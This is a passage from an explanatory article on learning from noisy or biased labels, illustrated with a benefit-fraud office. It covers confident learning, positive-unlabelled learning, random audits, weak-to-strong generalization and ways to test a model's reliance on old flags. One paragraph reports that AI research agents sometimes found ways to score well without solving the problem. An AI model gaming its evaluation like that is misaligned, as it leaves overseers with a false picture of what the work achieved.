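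Confident learning can still help the office decide which labels to recheck. Between 40% and 57% of the labels it picked out in the document collection were bad, a much higher share than in a random selection. Deleting every label it picked out without checking would have thrown away many good ones.

Other methods are faster. The purpose-built audit in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* took 14 seconds to check 5,000 photos, while confident learning needed four extra rounds of training and about 23 minutes. But benefit files contain tables of facts, not photos, and no method is best everywhere. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites evidence that even strong versions of confident learning give considerably different results depending on the dataset and the kind of error.

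### Probabilities as labels, and missed fraud

A *soft label* is a probability used in place of a yes or no. The office could label each flagged claim 29% fraud and each unflagged one 0.2%. These labels add up to 1,000 frauds across all 100,000 claims, which is the right total. When an investigator clears a claim, its label falls to nearly zero, and the other labels stay the same.

This approach assumes that the probabilities are right. If flags are 40% accurate for one group and 15% for another, giving flags in both groups a label of 29% is unfair to the second. Soft labels can also come from people. If three of five reviewers, judging separately, call a post a violation, its label is 60%. Such labels are expensive, and confident learning may be a poor substitute. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the two on the same kind of small photos that Northcutt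 used, and found that the errors people recognised did not match those confident learning picked out.

*Positive-unlabelled learning* accounts for fraud that nobody found. It treats confirmed cases as positive and all other claims as unknown rather than honest. Suppose investigators check all 2,780 flags correctly and confirm the 800 frauds. A model learns to predict which claims are on the confirmed list. The office then estimates what share of all fraud reaches the list, here 80%, and divides the model's predictions by that share. A claim with a 40% chance of being on the list therefore has a 50% chance of being fraudulent, and the estimated number of frauds rises from 800 to the correct 1,000.

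The office can estimate the 80% from the model's average prediction for confirmed frauds that the office held back from training. This works if the facts on file clearly separate fraud from honest claims and the confirmed frauds are a random sample of all fraud. If the detector catches every fake nursery but no undeclared income, the model gives claims with undeclared income a score near zero, and dividing that score by 0.8 still leaves it near zero.

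The confirmed cases must also be correct. If the office skips the investigations and treats all 2,780 flags as confirmed fraud, the method estimates that almost 3.5% of claims are fraudulent, which is worse than the uncorrected 2.78%.

### Why the labels cannot reveal their own error rate

All these methods rely on an assumption about the errors, and the labels usually can't show whether it is true. Three very different situations would produce the same number of flags:

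| Situation | Fraudulent claims | Share of fraud caught | Share of honest claims flagged | Flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original example | 1,000 | 80% | 2% | 2,780 |
| A perfect detector | 2,780 | 100% | 0% | 2,780 |
| No fraud at all | 0 | – | 2.78% | 2,780 |

If most flagged people work part-time, part-time workers may commit more fraud, or the detector may misread their wages. The details of the claims can't show which explanation is right, because the files look the same in both cases.

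A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. With three or more independent detectors, the office can estimate each one's error rates from how often they agree, as long as each is better than guessing. But if all of them misread part-time wages, their agreement makes the false flags look correct.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for models that learn from several imperfect sources ("weak supervisors"). In one of their examples, two supervisors give the same answers in two imaginary worlds where the truth differs. A model trained on the first supervisor's answers does worse than that supervisor in one world and better in the other. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, no method can tell the two worlds apart, so in at least one of them any method will be wrong at least half the time about whether the training helps. Comparing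 the supervisors shows how their errors differ but doesn't reveal the error they share.

The paper also shows that picking the most accurate supervisor isn't enough, because a student model may filter out some errors and absorb others. In another example, the supervisors have the same average error in two cases, but the student's error is 6 in the first and 3 in the second, because in the first it absorbs the biggest mistake.

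A small number of trusted labels can be enough to choose between supervisors. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number needed depends mainly on how many real differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on how complex the student is. Their proofs cover a simple class of models that respond linearly to their labels, so the result may not hold exactly for large neural networks.

### Random audits

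The office can get trusted labels by investigating some claims regardless of their score. The probability of selection can vary between claims, as long as the office knows each claim's probability. It can then weight each result by the inverse of that probability, so a claim with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 claims.

Suppose the office investigates half of the flagged claims and 1% of the unflagged ones, all chosen at random:

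| | Claims | Investigated | Fraud found | Weight | Estimated fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 2,780 | 1,390 | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 97,220 | 972 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,362 | 402 | | 1,000 |

The weights lower the estimated share of fraudulent claims from 17% to 1% by correcting for how many flagged claims the office investigated. The office can use the same weights in training, so that the model learns from data that represents all claims, including some fraud that the old detector missed.

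The estimate for unflagged claims is rough. About one audit in seven would find no fraud among the 972 claims, giving an estimate of zero missed frauds. An audit that happened to find four cases would double the estimate to 400. Investigating 5% of the unflagged claims would be more reliable, since it would find about ten frauds on average, but it would take 4,861 investigations.

Nearly all the people investigated this way have done nothing wrong. In the smaller audit, 970 of the 972 unflagged claims are honest, and the office spends about 2,900 hours checking the group, at three hours per claim. It can make the audit less intrusive by starting with records it already holds and by continuing to pay people during the check. It should also tell people that it chose them at random, and keep the audit out of their files unless it finds something. In the Dutch fraud register, even a request for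 information could get a tick that collection staff read as fraud.

The auditors can also make mistakes, such as counting a missing receipt as fraud. They should judge the claims without seeing the flags, and a second person should recheck some of their decisions.

A lender has to take a financial risk to get this information. The lender in the earlier example had refused 400 people and could not tell whether 20 or 80 of them would have defaulted. If it approves 20 of them at random and four default, each case has a weight of 20, so the estimate is 80. The lender loses money on those four loans, and the four borrowers may end up worse off than if it had refused them. Small loans limit the harm. The lender could also exclude the riskiest applicants from the experiment, but people with no chance of selection have no weight, so the results would not cover them.

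Checking the software's decisions is easier in content moderation, because a platform can do it without leaving suspected abuse images online. It can block the images as usual and send a random sample to reviewers who don't know what the software decided. The reviewers should also see some posts the software allowed. Regular audits also provide fresh human labels, which kept a model's drift within limits in Taori and Hashimoto's analysis.

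### Models that outgrow their teachers

Audits are expensive, so it would help if a good model could learn from faulty labels without copying all the faults. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people.

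The researchers trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's answers. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the student closed:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

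If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has closed half the gap.

Students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which came out in 2019. On chess puzzles, students closed more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was not much weaker, but almost none of it with the weakest teachers. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, they usually closed only about 10%. This task may be the closest to content moderation, since it also depends on human judgment.

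The researchers then changed the loss so that the student could disagree with its teacher. Instead of the teacher's answer alone, the student learned from a mixture:

target = (1 − *α*) × teacher's probability + *α* × student's own verdict

The student's verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the teacher assigns a claim a 90% probability of being fraudulent, the student classifies it as honest, and *α* is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 90%, or 22.5%, so training mostly reinforces the student's verdict. *α* starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn the task before its own verdicts carry much weight. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the typical share of the gap closed on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In some other cases, such as when the student was not much stronger than the teacher, the change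 made little difference or worsened results.

A fraud office could not copy this method unchanged. The researchers set the student's cutoff so that half the examples in each batch counted as "yes", which suited their tasks because they had balanced the two classes. If 1% of claimants were cheating, that cutoff would teach the student that half of them were. The office would have to set the cutoff from the true fraud rate, which it can't get from the inherited labels. The method also reinforces the student's existing tendencies, including any bias it shares with the teacher.

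Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, especially late in training. On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have closed another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels. They also warned that large models may find a person's errors easier to imitate than a small model's, because large models have read so much human writing. If so, the experiments overstate how well a model would do when trained on officials' decisions.

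Later work has clarified the conditions for success. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that a student's accuracy is limited partly by how well its teacher's probabilities match reality. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that students surpass their teachers only if they learned enough in earlier training, and that their performance falls back towards the teacher's if training on the faulty labels goes on too long.

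The mix of people in the data matters too. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which the data include a minority group. A student with enough examples always beats its teacher if the minority's share is the same in the student's and teacher's training data. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat its teacher however many examples it gets. A city would take this risk if it trained a teacher on investigations of mostly older people and then used it to label everyone's claims. In the paper's experiments, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped, but the researchers had correct labels to confirm this.

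Some of the best recent results come from training only on the labels most likely to be correct. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used a teacher model's internal activity to train a small network to predict whether the teacher's answers were right, then kept only the answers with the highest scores. In one test on general-knowledge questions, the teacher answered 43.1% correctly, and a student with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered 73.8% correctly before training. The student's score rose to 74.7% after training on a random selection of the teacher's labels, 80.9% with the most trusted labels, and 81.2% with correct labels.

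The filter had learned from a different set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, so it didn't need correct labels for the new ones. But it became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also can't help with old human verdicts, because an official's decision from 2015 comes with no record of what the official was thinking.

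Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an attempt to have AI find better training methods. In a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between a small teacher model and a larger student model. Claude agents then closed 97% of it after five more days and about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic also reported that the agents sometimes found unexpected ways to score well without solving the problem. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. An office that picks a training method because it scored well on one test should therefore test it again on its own cases.

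### Testing how far a model depends on old verdicts

The office should first set aside a sample of claims with trusted labels for testing and never train on it. The random audit can supply this sample if the auditors judged the claims without seeing the flags. The sample should include enough claims from part-time workers, recent immigrants and other groups that the old detector may have misjudged to test the model on each group separately. A simple random sample may contain only a handful of claims from these groups, so the office can sample them at a higher rate and correct for that with weights.

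With this sample, the office can check whether the model's probabilities are right for each group. Among claims that the model scores at about 30%, roughly 30% should be fraudulent. If the figure is 30% for native speakers but 12% for non-native speakers, the model overestimates the risk for non-native speakers. The model could pass the same check perfectly on inherited labels, because the check would then only measure how well the model matches the old detector.

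To test how strongly an old flag sways the model, the office copies some honest claims from the trusted sample into a closed test system, adds a false flag to each and compares the scores before and after. A flag from the original detector is real evidence, so the score should rise, but the odds of fraud should grow by at most a factor of 40. The office can then add a second record that only copies the flag. If the score rises again, the model is counting the same evidence twice.

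The office can test training in a similar way by planting false fraud labels on 200 honest claims in a copy of the training data, training a new model and counting how many other honest claims it flags. It should do this once with claims chosen at random and once with claims that have something in common, such as part-time work. Many methods cope well with random mistakes, as the photo experiments showed, but the second version better imitates a biased detector.

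The last test checks whether clearing a flag also corrects the decisions that relied on it. The office takes 100 flags that investigators have cleared and recalculates every later decision without them, again in a closed copy of the system. It then checks whether the decisions that change in the copy also changed in the live system after the investigators cleared the flags. If 60 decisions change in the copy but only 40 of those changed in the live system, the other 20 people are still affected by a suspicion that the office has rejected, probably because of a copy or an old score that the records did not trace.

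Reversing a single flag will rarely change a retrained model, so before retraining, the office should reverse all the flags that share a cause. For example, it might correct every flag based on misread part-time wages, retrain the model and find that 300 other claimants now fall below the threshold for an investigation. The old flags had affected those claimants too, but they had no wrong flag of their own to appeal, so the office has to reopen their cases itself.
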